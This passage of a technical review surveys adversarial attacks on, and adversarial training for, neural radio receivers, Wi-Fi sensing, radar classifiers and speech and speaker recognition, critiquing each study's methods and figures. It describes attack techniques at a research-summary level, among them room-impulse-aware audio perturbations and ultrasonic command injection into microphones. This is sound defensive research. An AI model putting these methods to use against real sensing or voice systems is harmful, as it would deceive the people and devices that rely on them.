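According to *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022), researchers had done much less to defend radio classifiers than to attack them. Sinha and Soysal address part of this gap with the generator described earlier, which learns from the channel's statistics without knowing its state at any given moment. They tested it on the same dataset and network as Kim and colleagues, using only signals 10 dB above the noise. The whole experiment, including the channel, was simulated.

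The generator is trained to raise the classifier's loss, and it is also trained against two other networks, called discriminators. The first learns to distinguish the received perturbation from Gaussian noise, and the generator is rewarded for making this difficult, so that the attack will be hard to notice. The second compares the received perturbation with a gradient attack computed as if there were no channel, and the generator is rewarded for making the two similar.

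The second constraint pushes the generator towards undoing the channel, which wasted most of the attacker's power in the worked example above. Even so, the generator reduced accuracy as much as the other attacks that used only the channel's statistics, with roughly half the power (about 3 dB less).

For the defence, Sinha and Soysal retrained the classifier on both unaltered signals and signals with generated perturbations added. They compared this with adversarial training on single-step gradient perturbations and on perturbations from PGM, an earlier generator. Both of these methods ignore the channel.

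They show the results as curves of accuracy against attack power:

| Attack on the retrained classifier | Trained on gradient perturbations | Trained on PGM perturbations | Trained with the channel-aware generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel-aware generator | Little gain | Little gain | Large gain |
| Gradient attack adjusted for the channel | Some gain | Not reported | Large gain |
| PGM attack adjusted for the channel | Some gain | Not reported | Large gain |

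The retrained classifier also became more accurate overall, with no sign here of the usual drop in clean accuracy. Noise augmentation also helped, improving accuracy against the generator's attack at all powers when $\sigma$ was 0.005. Sinha and Soysal consider it impractical because choosing $\sigma$ and $k$ well would require knowing the attacker's current channel.

The generator's advantage may come mostly from channel-aware training, since both rival methods trained on perturbations that had never passed through a channel. Comparing it with a gradient search through randomly drawn channels, like the training loop described earlier, would have shown whether the generator itself helps or whether any channel-aware training would work as well. Sinha and Soysal also used the same channel distribution throughout and don't say whether they recomputed the attacks against the retrained classifier.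 Recomputed attacks might succeed more often.

Other work on modulation classifiers combines adversarial training with other defences. *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (2024) adds label smoothing, which discourages full confidence in any class, and neural rejection, which lets the model reject suspicious inputs. The combination outperformed two earlier defences on real radio signals. Using real signals makes the clean data more realistic, but it does not imply that the perturbations were transmitted. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) uses adversarial training within meta-learning, which prepares a model to adapt quickly to new attacks, and computes the perturbations on substitute models. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) denoises the signal before classification instead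 of retraining the classifier.

### Mixing two attacks in semantic communication

A conventional radio link is designed to deliver every bit correctly. In semantic communication, the sender instead uses a neural network to turn an image into a short list of learned features, and transmits those. A second network at the receiver rebuilds the image or classifies it directly. This saves transmission time, but every message must pass through a neural network.

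Nan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Physical-layer Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-based Semantic Communications*, built such a system and attacked it in a simulation with a fading channel. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR10) and ten classes of larger photographs from ImageNet. Most tests had a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB and a PSR of −4 dB.

The SemAdv attack uses a generator trained to cause errors on one class of image without affecting the others. The attacker does not need to know which image is being sent. When aimed at the digit 2, SemAdv reduced accuracy on that class by 17 percentage points. The loss was 18 points for birds in CIFAR10 and 60 points for frogs in ImageNet, with less than 10 points lost on other classes. The second attack, PGM, causes errors across classes. On CIFAR10, it made the receiver assign almost every image to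 the same class.

Nan and colleagues describe SemAdv as imperceptible because the rebuilt images still look normal, but a receiver might still detect the attack by monitoring the total received power. At −4 dB, the perturbation has 40% of the signal's power, four times as much as the noise, which has 10%.

Their defence, SemMixed, trains against both attacks:

1. Train the communication system normally, then train a SemAdv generator and a PGM generator against it.
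2. Leave every second batch of images unaltered, to preserve clean accuracy.
3. For each remaining batch, choose one of the two generators at random. If it is SemAdv, choose the targeted class at random as well.
4. Add the perturbations to the transmitted symbols and adjust the communication system to reduce its loss.

Nan and colleagues start from a trained system because using strong perturbations from the beginning did not seem to help. Training on either attack alone also improved robustness, but for the quality of the rebuilt images, protection against one attack did not carry over well to the other. Under each attack, SemMixed performed nearly as well as the better of the two systems trained on a single attack, and its accuracy varied less from class to class.

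| Images | Effect of SemAdv on the targeted class before the defence | Average accuracy under attack after SemMixed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17 points lower | Near 100%, about the same as without an attack |
| CIFAR10 | 18 points lower | About 5 points below accuracy without an attack |

One column gives the result for one class and the other gives the average over ten, so the difference between them is not the gain. The benefit is also less clear for image quality than for classification. SemMixed improved image quality on MNIST, but Nan and colleagues found no further improvement in a comparison across noise levels.

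SemMixed has no inner maximization over perturbations. Both generators stay fixed while the communication system is updated, so the procedure is closer to training on a library of perturbations, though the generators can produce endless variations. The defence tests also used only SemAdv and PGM. Nan and colleagues tried projected gradient descent against the undefended system but did not report it against the hardened one. Their attack model is also simpler than the one Kim and colleagues used, because it doesn't give the attacker a separate channel to the receiver. The results show that one model can learn to resist two very different kinds of perturbation without much loss on either, but not how it would perform against a generator trained specifically to defeat it.

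### Recognising individual transmitters

Small manufacturing flaws make every radio transmitter slightly different. RF fingerprinting uses these differences to recognise a device from its signal, for example to check whether a Wi-Fi transmitter is on a list of trusted devices. An eavesdropper can also use it to track people's devices, and a transmitter may be able to prevent this by adding an adversarial perturbation to its own signal.

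Yuan and Sahay (2025), in *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*, take the eavesdropper's side. The model under attack therefore belongs to the party usually considered the adversary, but the technical problem is the same as for any other receiver. The signals are more realistic than those in the studies above because they come from existing over-the-air Wi-Fi recordings of 30 transmitters on several days. The models were trained on four days of recordings and tested on a fifth day. However, the perturbations were computed after the signals were recorded and then added to the recordings.

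Yuan and Sahay mainly proposed a classifier that takes a spectrogram, a table of the signal's frequencies over time, as input. They also tested adversarial training by comparing this classifier with ones trained on single-step and multi-step gradient perturbations.

Without an attack, the spectrogram classifier was 88% accurate, and Yuan and Sahay tuned the adversarially trained models to have similar clean accuracy. Under attack, an undefended classifier's accuracy fell to about 30% with single-step perturbations and 20% with multi-step ones. The adversarially trained models kept their accuracy up to a PSR of about −27 dB, where the perturbation has 0.2% of the signal's power, and then declined. Against single-step attacks, they fell as much as 40 percentage points below the spectrogram classifier. Under multi-step attacks, the spectrogram classifier's accuracy fell to 60% when the attacker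 had used a network with the same design, and to around 80% when the designs differed.

The comparison is not quite fair to adversarial training, because each model was trained at a single perturbation strength, and training at low power gives no reason to expect protection at high power. Yuan and Sahay chose the strength to give high accuracy overall while keeping some robustness. They also tried training at several strengths at once, which helped a little against strong perturbations but reduced accuracy against weak ones.

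Training on a single attack algorithm can give misleading results. The model trained on single-step perturbations became more accurate as single-step attacks grew stronger, and above −10 dB it beat the spectrogram classifier. Its accuracy did not rise this way under multi-step attacks. Yuan and Sahay attribute the rise to catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to handle the particular perturbations that one gradient step produces but stays vulnerable to others.

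The reported precision and recall imply that about three-quarters of the test signals from known transmitters belonged to one of the two classes. If the attacked signals had the same mix, a model that always chose the more common class would be about 75% accurate. An accuracy of 80% under attack would be only slightly better than that baseline, and 60% would be worse.

### Learned 5G receivers and missing gradients

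Adversarial training depends on finding harmful perturbations, and some receivers happen to make them hard to find. Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026) show this for simulated 5G receivers in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*. They did not train a defence, but their result matters for training one.

In these receivers, a neural network outputs a number for each transmitted bit. A large positive number means the bit is almost certainly 1, and a large negative number means it is almost certainly 0. Over ten rounds, a conventional error-correcting decoder checks these estimates against known relationships between the bits and corrects mistakes. The usual measure of failure is the block error rate, the share of data blocks that still contain an error after decoding.

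A standard attack computes the gradient of the final error with respect to the received signal by working back through all ten rounds. Each round uses the function $\tanh$, which flattens out for large inputs. Doubling the input from 2 to 4 raises the output only from 0.964 to 0.999. When the network's confidence is high, the gradient therefore shrinks at nearly every step. In one receiver, it fell from about $10^{-3}$ after one round to $10^{-7}$ after five, about as small as the computer's arithmetic could resolve.

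As a result, 100 steps of projected gradient descent did no more damage than random noise of the same power, which could have been mistaken for robustness. Saini and colleagues also computed the gradient in two other ways. One adds up the errors after every decoding round, so the early rounds still contribute. The other skips the decoder and pushes the network's bit estimates towards the wrong sign.

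The table gives the power at which one receiver lost half its blocks to perturbations computed for one set of channels and tested on another.

| Perturbation | PSR | Share of the signal's power |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.5 dB | 71% |
| Standard gradient attack | About the same as noise | About the same as noise |
| Errors added up over all rounds | −5 dB | 32% |
| Wrong bit estimates, skipping the decoder | −10 dB | 10% |

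The attack that skips the decoder needed about a seventh of the power of random noise. At −12 dB, it destroyed 23% of blocks on new channels, compared with 0.014% for the attack that adds up errors over the rounds. The first attack concentrated on the pilot symbols, known values that the receiver uses to estimate the channel. Their positions stay the same when the channel changes, which probably explains why the attack transferred so well. If the attacker already knew the channel, both attacks destroyed nearly all blocks at every power tested.

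These figures are for an unusually strong attacker. Saini and colleagues added the perturbation directly at the receiver's two antennas and could choose its value at each antenna separately. A real transmitter sends one signal that reaches both antennas, so it cannot produce most of those combinations of values. They also assumed perfect timing in the simulation.

Adversarial training with the standard gradient would use examples no more harmful than noise, and a test with the same gradient would then appear to confirm that the training had worked. Computing the loss before the decoder avoids both problems and takes less computation, because the gradient no longer has to pass back through ten rounds of decoding. A defender would still have to choose between searching for one perturbation that works across many channels and searching for a new one for each channel. When the attacker knew the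 channel, the receiver lost nearly all blocks, which is a reason to include the second kind in training.

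## Do physical limits on the attacker change the results for Wi-Fi sensing and radar?

Physical limits on the attacker change the measured results considerably. In Wi-Fi sensing tests, they cut the success rate of attacks on activity recognition by half to three-quarters. For radar images, they determine which kind of adversarial training works. But a lower success rate does not always mean a weaker attacker, because a search under extra limits can miss attacks that exist.

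### How radio waves reveal people and objects

Wi-Fi sensing measures the channel, meaning how the room alters the signal. A communication receiver tries to undo those changes so that it can recover a message. To measure the channel, the receiver compares each packet's pilot symbols with their known values. Wi-Fi spreads a packet over many narrow frequencies called subcarriers. For each subcarrier and each pair of antennas, the receiver stores one complex number, which gives the loss of strength and the shift in phase. These numbers are called channel state information (CSI). They change from packet to packet when someone walking through the room changes the reflections, and a neural network can learn which changes go with walking or falling.

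A radar sends its own signal and listens for echoes. Many radars transmit a tone whose frequency rises at a steady rate $S$. An echo from an object at distance $d$ arrives $2d/c$ seconds late, where $c$ is the speed of light, and by then the transmitted tone has moved on. The two frequencies differ by

$$f = \frac{2dS}{c}$$

If the transmitted tone rises by 30 MHz per microsecond, the echo from an object 15 metres away differs from it by 3 MHz, and each further metre adds 0.2 MHz. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the radar finds speed from the change in phase between successive sweeps and direction from the differences between the signals at its antennas. Ultra-wideband radar instead sends pulses a few nanoseconds long, and the shape of the echo depends on the object's size, shape and material. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) records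 echoes from many antenna positions and combines them into an image, as if it had one very large antenna.

### Wi-Fi sensing with and without physical limits

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, testing five neural networks, from a simple multilayer perceptron (MLP) to a transformer, on four public datasets. Two datasets, both called NTU-Fi, were recorded in a laboratory. The other two, from CSI-Bench, were recorded with commercial devices in real homes and offices. Each pair has one dataset for recognising activities and one for identifying people.

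All the attacks were digital. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes altered the CSI after the receiver had extracted it, because the receiver's automatic gain control and synchronisation do not provide usable gradients. They used a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) ranged from −40 to −5 dB.

In half of the tests, only this energy limit applied. In the other half, the algorithm also processed the perturbation at each step to make it resemble real radio interference:

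- It spread the perturbation over neighbouring subcarriers, since echoes in a room affect nearby frequencies in similar ways.
- It smoothed the perturbation over time, since people move slowly compared with the rate of packets.
- It mixed the values across antennas to match the correlations in the clean recording.

A small penalty also discouraged perturbations that made the data look statistically unusual. The table shows average attack success rates. A tailored attack uses full knowledge of the model to compute a new perturbation for each recording. A universal attack uses one perturbation for all recordings. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested the universal attack only at −10 dB.

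| Task and dataset | Tailored, energy limit only | Tailored, physical limits | Universal, energy limit only | Universal, physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities, NTU-Fi | 53.5% | 27.1% | 59.1% | 30.3% |
| Activities, CSI-Bench | 75.4% | 19.3% | 72.3% | 20.5% |
| Identity, NTU-Fi | 8.2% | 7.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Identity, CSI-Bench | 2.2% | 5.4% | 10.9% | 0.1% |

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that unconstrained attacks greatly overstate the risk over the air, and that identifying people is inherently harder to attack than activity recognition. That comparison is uncertain because the attacks had different goals. An attack on activity recognition succeeded if the model gave any wrong answer, while an attack on identification succeeded only if the model named a particular other person.

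### Weaker attacks or a harder search?

For identification on CSI-Bench, the tailored attack's success rate rose from 2.2% to 5.4% when physical limits were added to the energy limit. Every perturbation that obeys the physical limits also obeys the energy limit, so the search with only an energy limit must have missed successful perturbations that it was allowed to use.

The results for the MLP suggest the same thing. On NTU-Fi activities, tailored attacks on it succeeded 4.2% of the time on average over the four strengths. Their success rate at −10 dB was therefore at most 17%, while the universal attack reached 34.3% at that strength. Perturbations computed on other networks also did better than tailored ones, succeeding against the MLP 7.5% of the time on average over the same four strengths. An attacker who knows the model could have used any of these perturbations, so the tailored search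 was probably failing to find ones that work. Part of the universal attack's advantage may come from its energy limit, which depends on the average recording and is therefore looser for weak ones. Still, the low success rate of tailored attacks is poor support for the claim that the MLP is the most robust of the five networks.

The physical limits may also have made the search harder. When projected gradient descent enforces a limit, it should leave a perturbation that already obeys the limit unchanged, but smoothing can alter a perturbation that is already smooth enough. For example, if each pass replaces a value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, a single spike of height 1 becomes (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) after one pass and (0.06, 0.25, 0.38, 0.25, 0.06) after two. The published algorithm smooths the perturbation at every step, so it keeps altering perturbations that already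 obey the limit. It also used the same 100 steps and five random starts as the search without physical limits.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes found that the limits raised the time needed per attack, from 11.5 to 47.3 milliseconds for one network, and they count this as a burden on the attacker. But the number of steps was fixed, so the increase mainly reflects time spent applying the limits. It doesn't measure how many steps a good attack would need.

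A better test would search over an unsmoothed pattern, smooth it before it reaches the classifier, and pass the gradient through the smoothing. Every pattern the classifier received would then be smooth, and no step would undo the previous one. The tester could add steps and random starts until the success rate stopped rising. If most of the drop remained, physically possible attacks would really be weaker. Physical limits probably do explain at least part of the drop, since smoothing rules out most of the fine patterns that gradient attacks exploit, but the present results don't show how much.

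### Is the real risk lower?

Even a perfect search would show only the effect of these particular limits, and a real attacker may not be bound by them. The mixing across antennas follows the clean recording, which reflects the legitimate transmitter's position, but a signal from another part of the room would produce different correlations. Human movement changes the channel slowly, but an attacker's transmitter can change its signal from one packet to the next. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes call their limits a proxy and say they still need to check them against real wireless attacks.

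The energy limits are also hard to translate into transmitter power. Before the attack, software rescaled the amplitudes on each subcarrier by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. If a subcarrier's amplitude averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, a change of 0.32 in the rescaled data is about 3% of the original amplitude. A PSR in this study therefore can't be compared directly with one for a communication receiver.

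Some physical attacks also multiply the measured channel instead of adding to it, for example by altering the pilot symbols. Doubling every channel value is equivalent to adding a perturbation as strong as the signal itself (a PSR of 0 dB), which has about three times the energy of the strongest attack tested. Tests with digital attacks can therefore overstate the danger of fine patterns while missing larger changes that are easy to transmit.

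### What the Wi-Fi defences achieved

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested two defences. For adversarial training, they took networks trained on clean data and trained them further on perturbations at −20 dB, with no physical limits. For randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies described earlier, they trained the networks with random noise. They tested both at −10 dB, with 200 steps and ten random starts.

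| Task and dataset | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust | Smoothing: clean | Smoothing: robust | Smoothing: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities, NTU-Fi | 95.2% | 36.3% | 93.7% | 28.6% | 82.1% |
| Activities, CSI-Bench | 84.4% | 9.0% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 39.1% |
| Identity, NTU-Fi | 95.8% | 99.9% | 96.5% | 97.8% | 82.5% |
| Identity, CSI-Bench | 97.6% | 98.5% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 86.1% |

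They give no attack success rates for the defended networks and no results for undefended networks in the same test, so the gain from either defence is unknown. On CSI-Bench activities, adversarially trained networks misclassified 91% of inputs, so undefended ones could not have done much worse. For identification on CSI-Bench, attacks at −10 dB had succeeded only 1.4% of the time against undefended networks, so the high robust accuracy there is mostly due to the attack being ineffective even without a defence.

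For identification, robust accuracy is also higher than clean accuracy. That should be impossible, because an attacker can always leave the input unchanged. The robust accuracy figure probably measures something else, such as how often the attacker failed to make the model predict a chosen person.

The certified figures give the share of inputs for which smoothing guarantees the correct answer against every perturbation up to a certain size (L2 norm), which averaged 0.59 or less. An NTU-Fi recording contains 85,500 values. If rescaling gives each value a typical magnitude of 1, the whole recording has a norm of about 292, and a perturbation at −10 dB has a norm of about 92. The guarantee would then cover only perturbations far smaller than those in the attack test, which would explain how certified accuracy can be 82.1% when robust accuracy is 28.6%.

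Gopalakrishnan and Hailes prefer smoothing overall. In activity recognition, however, smoothing did worse than adversarial training on one dataset and better on the other, and the results varied greatly between networks. The test also put adversarial training at a disadvantage, because the perturbations had ten times the energy of those used in training. Training and testing under the same physical limits would have been more informative, but the study does not report this combination.

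### An early test on ultra-wideband radar

An older study shows that an attack can look harmless until its designer accounts for the physical conditions. For *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems*, Guesmi and Alouani (2022) recorded radar echoes from cars, pedestrians, cyclists and trams on a university campus. They trained a small network on 800 echoes, and it classified 99.3% of the test echoes correctly. They then added perturbations to the recorded waveforms.

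Tailored perturbations of up to 0.002 per sample succeeded 87% of the time with perfect timing, but only 1% of the time with a random delay. Guesmi and Alouani then searched for a single pattern that worked at many delays, which restored much of the attack's strength when they allowed larger perturbations. Filtering out frequencies outside the radar's normal range weakened this pattern. But when they included the frequency limit in the search, perturbations of up to 0.05 succeeded 84% of the time despite the filter.

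They also tested adversarial training, using examples tailored to each echo, perfectly timed and limited to 0.002. The trained network still classified 99% of clean echoes correctly, and it resisted weak versions of their final attack, a short pattern arriving at a random time. Stronger versions still succeeded, as did patterns broadcast repeatedly.

This is a narrow test of adversarial training. The training limit was 0.002, at which a random delay had already made tailored attacks nearly useless. The limit used elsewhere in the study was 0.05, which is 25 times larger. Guesmi and Alouani warn that training on stronger perturbations may reduce clean accuracy. Training on patterns with random delays and realistic frequencies would have matched the attack better, and might have given the same protection with weaker perturbations.

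### Radar images with modelled reflections

The clearest evidence that physical limits matter in training comes from SAR images of vehicles. In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022) added up to three artificial reflections to each image instead of editing its pixels freely. Seven numbers describe each reflection's properties, including its strength, position, length and orientation. A formula turns these numbers into radar echoes and then into an image, and a gradient-based search adjusts the numbers.

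An extra reflector is part of the scene, so adding one is not strictly a sensor-level attack. But the forward model would be much the same for a transmitter that sends false echoes.

Peng and colleagues trained one network on images with three added reflections and another on images with ordinary pixel perturbations. To save time, their search used one random start and 20 steps during training, compared with 100 starts and up to 90 steps in the tests. The table shows accuracy on images of ten vehicle types.

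| Test | Normal training | Trained on reflections | Trained on pixel perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| One reflection | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| Two reflections | 17.6% | 62.5% | 19.3% |
| Three reflections | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| Pixel perturbations | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

Pixel training gave almost no protection against added reflections. Training on reflections helped greatly against them, even with a much weaker search, but made the network more vulnerable to pixel perturbations. This may be acceptable to a defender who expects only physical attacks, but it means pixel tests can rank two networks in the wrong order. *ARMOR* (2026), a system for running adversarially trained SAR classifiers on small hardware, still defines robustness as accuracy under projected gradient descent, so its scores may be a poor measure of resistance to reflectors.

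Peng and colleagues ran the whole experiment on a computer. Their forward model adds the brightness of the reflection to the brightness of the image, but real radar echoes are waves and can cancel each other. Two echoes with strengths of 0.6 and 0.4 can add up to anything from 0.2 to 1.0 depending on their phases, while the model always gives 1.0.

*SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) criticises earlier scattering-based attacks for leaving out the imaging process. Its attack changes how a three-dimensional target reflects radar waves, then simulates the echoes and the image. It beat digital attacks by over 30% on convolutional networks and over 13% on transformers, so a more physically realistic attack is not always weaker.

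The attacker also has to average over viewing angles. In *SAIPAS* (2025), four simulated reflectors fooled a classifier 69.1% of the time when the attack had to keep working as the radar's angle changed. In Peng and colleagues' tests against the same type of network, three reflections succeeded 91.9% of the time, but each attack had to work on only one image. The two studies differ in other ways, but a fixed reflector would have to meet the harder condition of working as the angle changes.

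### From the received waveform to the image

For an attacker who transmits false echoes, the training search needs a gradient that runs from the image back to the waveform, as in the body-scanner study by Dorje and colleagues. Their basic model of the measurements is

$$y = H\alpha + Dw + n$$

Here $\alpha$ is the reflectivity of each point in the scene, and $H$ turns the scene into the echoes recorded at each scanner position. The attacker chooses the strength and phase $w$ at each position, $D$ accounts for the path to the scanner, and $n$ is noise. The simplest imaging method calculates $\hat\alpha = H^*y$, where the star marks the conjugate transpose. If the attacker wants the image $t$ and pays a penalty $\lambda$ for power, the gradient with respect to $w$ is proportional to

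$$D^*H(\hat\alpha - t) + \lambda w$$

The search takes the difference between the current image and the desired one, calculates the echoes that this difference would produce, and corrects them for the attacker's path. These steps apply the chain rule, which software can also apply to more complicated imaging methods, including neural networks.

Dorje and colleagues tested ten methods, five of them based on learning. In one test, the attacker tried to hide an object using at most a tenth of the scanner's signal power. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the simplest method's output scored 0.97 against the attacker's blank image and 0.08 against the true image. The most resistant neural network's output scored 0.05 against the blank image and 0.77 against the true one. With no cap on power, the attacker needed an average of 0.23 times the scanner's power to hide an object from the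 classical methods and 4.6 times to hide one from the learned methods.

The learned methods may be more robust, or the search may have been less effective against them, as with the Wi-Fi networks. Three of the five networks also worked only on simulated data, so the methods were not all compared under the same conditions.

Dorje and colleagues often needed many attempts to record one usable attack waveform for their simulation, because the two radars had to stay synchronised. Their simulated attacker does not have to overcome this difficulty.

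They leave defences, including imaging methods that account for adversarial perturbations, to future work. In a training loop built on their gradient, the search should draw a new timing error at each step. Otherwise, the network would train against an attacker with better synchronisation than the researchers could easily achieve in their laboratory.

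## What has been shown for microphones and speech systems?

Adversarial training makes speech and speaker recognition far more accurate when an attacker adds a quiet perturbation to a recording, and results from 2026 confirm this for large, current models. However, the studies below trained models on changes made directly to the stored waveform, not on sound played through a real or simulated room. The protection can also disappear when an attack changes the waveform differently from the attacks used in training.

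### How a room changes an attack

Sound from a loudspeaker reaches a microphone many times, first by the direct path and then as echoes from walls and furniture. The room impulse response (RIR) gives the strength and delay of each arrival. It is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker made a single click. For any other signal $x$, the recording at sample $n$ is

$$(h * x)(n) = \sum_{k=0}^{M-1} h(k)\,x(n-k)$$

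where $h(k)$ is the strength of the sound that arrives $k$ samples late and $M$ is the length of the RIR. This operation, known as convolution, adds up delayed copies of the signal.

A sound and its echo can cancel or reinforce each other. Suppose the echo of a 500 Hz tone is 80% as strong as the direct sound. If the echo travels 34 cm further than the direct sound, it arrives half a cycle late and the tone drops to 20% of its direct strength. If it travels 69 cm further, it arrives a full cycle late and the tone grows to 180%. Moving the microphone slightly can therefore spoil an attack that depends on exact sample values.

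In 2019 and 2020, researchers learned to optimise attacks for many rooms at once. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) used expectation over transformation, the method behind the 3D-printed turtle, with simulated rooms in place of camera views. The researchers first searched for a perturbation that worked in one random room. They then raised the loudness limit slightly and continued until the perturbation worked in several random rooms at once. The attacks succeeded only in simulated rooms.

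In *IMPERIO*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) describe each room with ten random numbers: three for its size, three for the position of the loudspeaker, three for the position of the microphone and one for how quickly sound fades. A simulator turns these into a room impulse response (RIR). Convolution with the RIR is added as a layer in front of the speech recogniser, so the gradient can pass through it. They report that their attacks also worked in real rooms, even without a direct line between loudspeaker and microphone. Attacks computed with simulated RIRs were more robust than those computed with measured ones.

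In *Real-Time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2020) measured how much an attack improves when the search for it accounts for a simulated room. They optimised a one-second pattern that repeats under any speech and makes the model identify the speaker as someone the attacker chose. The pattern's peak was about 11% of the speech's peak. When tested in a simulated room, it succeeded 1.33% of the time if the search had ignored the room and 90.19% if the search had included room impulse responses (RIRs). The 20 test positions were new, but they were in the same simulated room as the 100 used in the search. An attack that works in a simulation like this can still fail in a real office.

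All three papers apply the same RIR to the speech and the perturbation, as if both came from one loudspeaker. If a person is talking while the attacker's loudspeaker plays from another part of the room, the recording is

$$y = h_1 * x + h_2 * a + n$$

with one RIR for the person's voice $x$, another for the attacker's signal $a$, and noise $n$. This has the same form as the model of a radio receiver under attack.

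### Different attacks need different labels

When an attacker adds a quiet perturbation to speech, the correct output is still what the person said, so the usual min-max objective applies unchanged.

Replayed or synthetic speech is a different problem because the system may transcribe every word correctly and still mistake the voice for a live person's. Defending against this requires a detector that labels recordings as live or fake. In adversarial training, the detector would learn from fake recordings altered to make it label them as live. The altered voice should still be close enough to the imitated person's to pass speaker recognition. Otherwise, the detector will learn to stop attacks that would have failed anyway.

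With an inaudible signal, the microphone itself creates the command. Suppose that $m$ is the command and the attacker sends it as $(1+m)\cos\omega t$, where $\omega$ is an ultrasonic frequency. The squared term in the microphone's response produces

$$(1+m)^2\cos^2\omega t = \tfrac{1}{2} + m + \tfrac{1}{2}m^2 + \text{ultrasound}$$

The filter removes the ultrasound, which leaves the command $m$ and a distortion $m^2/2$. The model should ignore this command, so the training examples need the label "no command". Labelling them with the command's words would make the model better at obeying it. The training data also needs ordinary spoken commands for comparison, so that the model can learn to recognise the distortion. If an attacker could remove every such trace, the model would receive the same waveform as from a real speaker, and training could not teach it to tell the two apart.

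The training results below concern only quiet perturbations. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) also reports a preliminary test on synthetic speech, but that test used input transformations such as filtering and compression, not adversarial training. The transformations helped, though synthetic speech was harder to stop than adversarial perturbations.

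### Speaker recognition

In their main tests of adversarial training, Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to identify 251 speakers. They used ten steps of projected gradient descent to alter each training example, changing each sample of the waveform by at most 0.002. The ten steps and the weight update together require about 11 times as many passes through the network as normal training.

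They also combined adversarial training with a new defence called FeCo, which divides the recording's features into partly random groups and averages each group. Because the grouping is partly random, each search step averages the gradient over ten draws, so a weight update takes about 101 passes. The table shows accuracy under attacks that took each defence into account.

| Attack | Normal training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with FeCo |
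|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| Gradient search, 10 steps | 0% | 58.2% | 93.7% |
| Gradient search, 100 steps | 0% | 53.8% | 85.5% |
| FAKEBOB, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs | 0.4% | 85.6% | 98.1% |
| Kenansville, which removes the weakest frequencies | 0.0% | 0.0% | 39.9% |

FeCo's 85.5% accuracy overstates its robustness. When Chen and colleagues averaged each attack step over 275 random draws and used smaller steps, accuracy fell to 60.6% on a sample of 1,000 recordings. Smaller steps also reduced the accuracy of plain adversarial training to 47.0%, so FeCo was still more accurate by nearly 14 percentage points. The attack on FeCo needed 275 times as many passes through the model.

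Another attack in the study has no fixed limit on perturbation size and searches for the smallest perturbation that works. It always defeated the adversarially trained model, but it needed a perturbation about nine times as large in amplitude as it did against the undefended model.

Plain adversarial training gave no protection against Kenansville. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the difference between Kenansville, which uses signal processing, and attacks that search with gradients. The size of the change probably matters too, because removing frequencies can alter samples by far more than 0.002. When they added Kenansville to the training, the model became no more resistant to it and much less accurate on normal speech.

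### Speech recognition and random noise

A speech recogniser outputs a whole sentence, so researchers usually measure its word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says two words and the model writes five wrong ones, the WER is 250%.

An early paper, *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (2018), used adversarial training with single-step perturbations, which are quick to compute but give weaker protection than multi-step ones. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, point out that strong attacks take much longer to compute for speech recognisers than for classifiers, which makes adversarial training slow.

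One study trained DeepSpeech2, an established speech recogniser, for one more pass through the data with random noise added instead of adversarial examples. In use, the system applies randomised smoothing with 16 noisy copies of each recording. It votes word by word, because 100 noisy copies typically produce 100 different transcripts and a vote on whole sentences would fail.

On 100 recordings, the stronger of two noise levels raised the WER without an attack from 8% to 14%, but attackers needed much louder perturbations. Audio studies usually state the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the perturbation-to-signal ratio with the opposite sign. To make the model output a chosen sentence, a perturbation needed an SNR of 8 dB, compared with 27 dB for the undefended model. This is about nine times the amplitude and clearly audible. A 50-step gradient attack that only had to cause errors raised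 the undefended model's WER to 100% at 25 dB, but needed 10 to 15 dB against the defended models. These attacks were adaptive, averaging the gradient over 16 draws of noise.

A model's ability to handle noise does not by itself protect it from adversarial perturbations. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) found that Whisper, a speech recogniser known for handling noisy recordings, was about as vulnerable to them as earlier models. Olivier and Raj's defence differs from noise tolerance alone because it adds noise much louder than the perturbation and then takes a vote among the resulting transcripts.

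Multi-step adversarial training has since become practical for speech. *Robust Automatic Speech Recognition via WavAugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training* (2023) uses the min-max objective with projected gradient descent, and two studies from 2026 apply adversarial training to versions of Whisper.

### Models adapted from a public one

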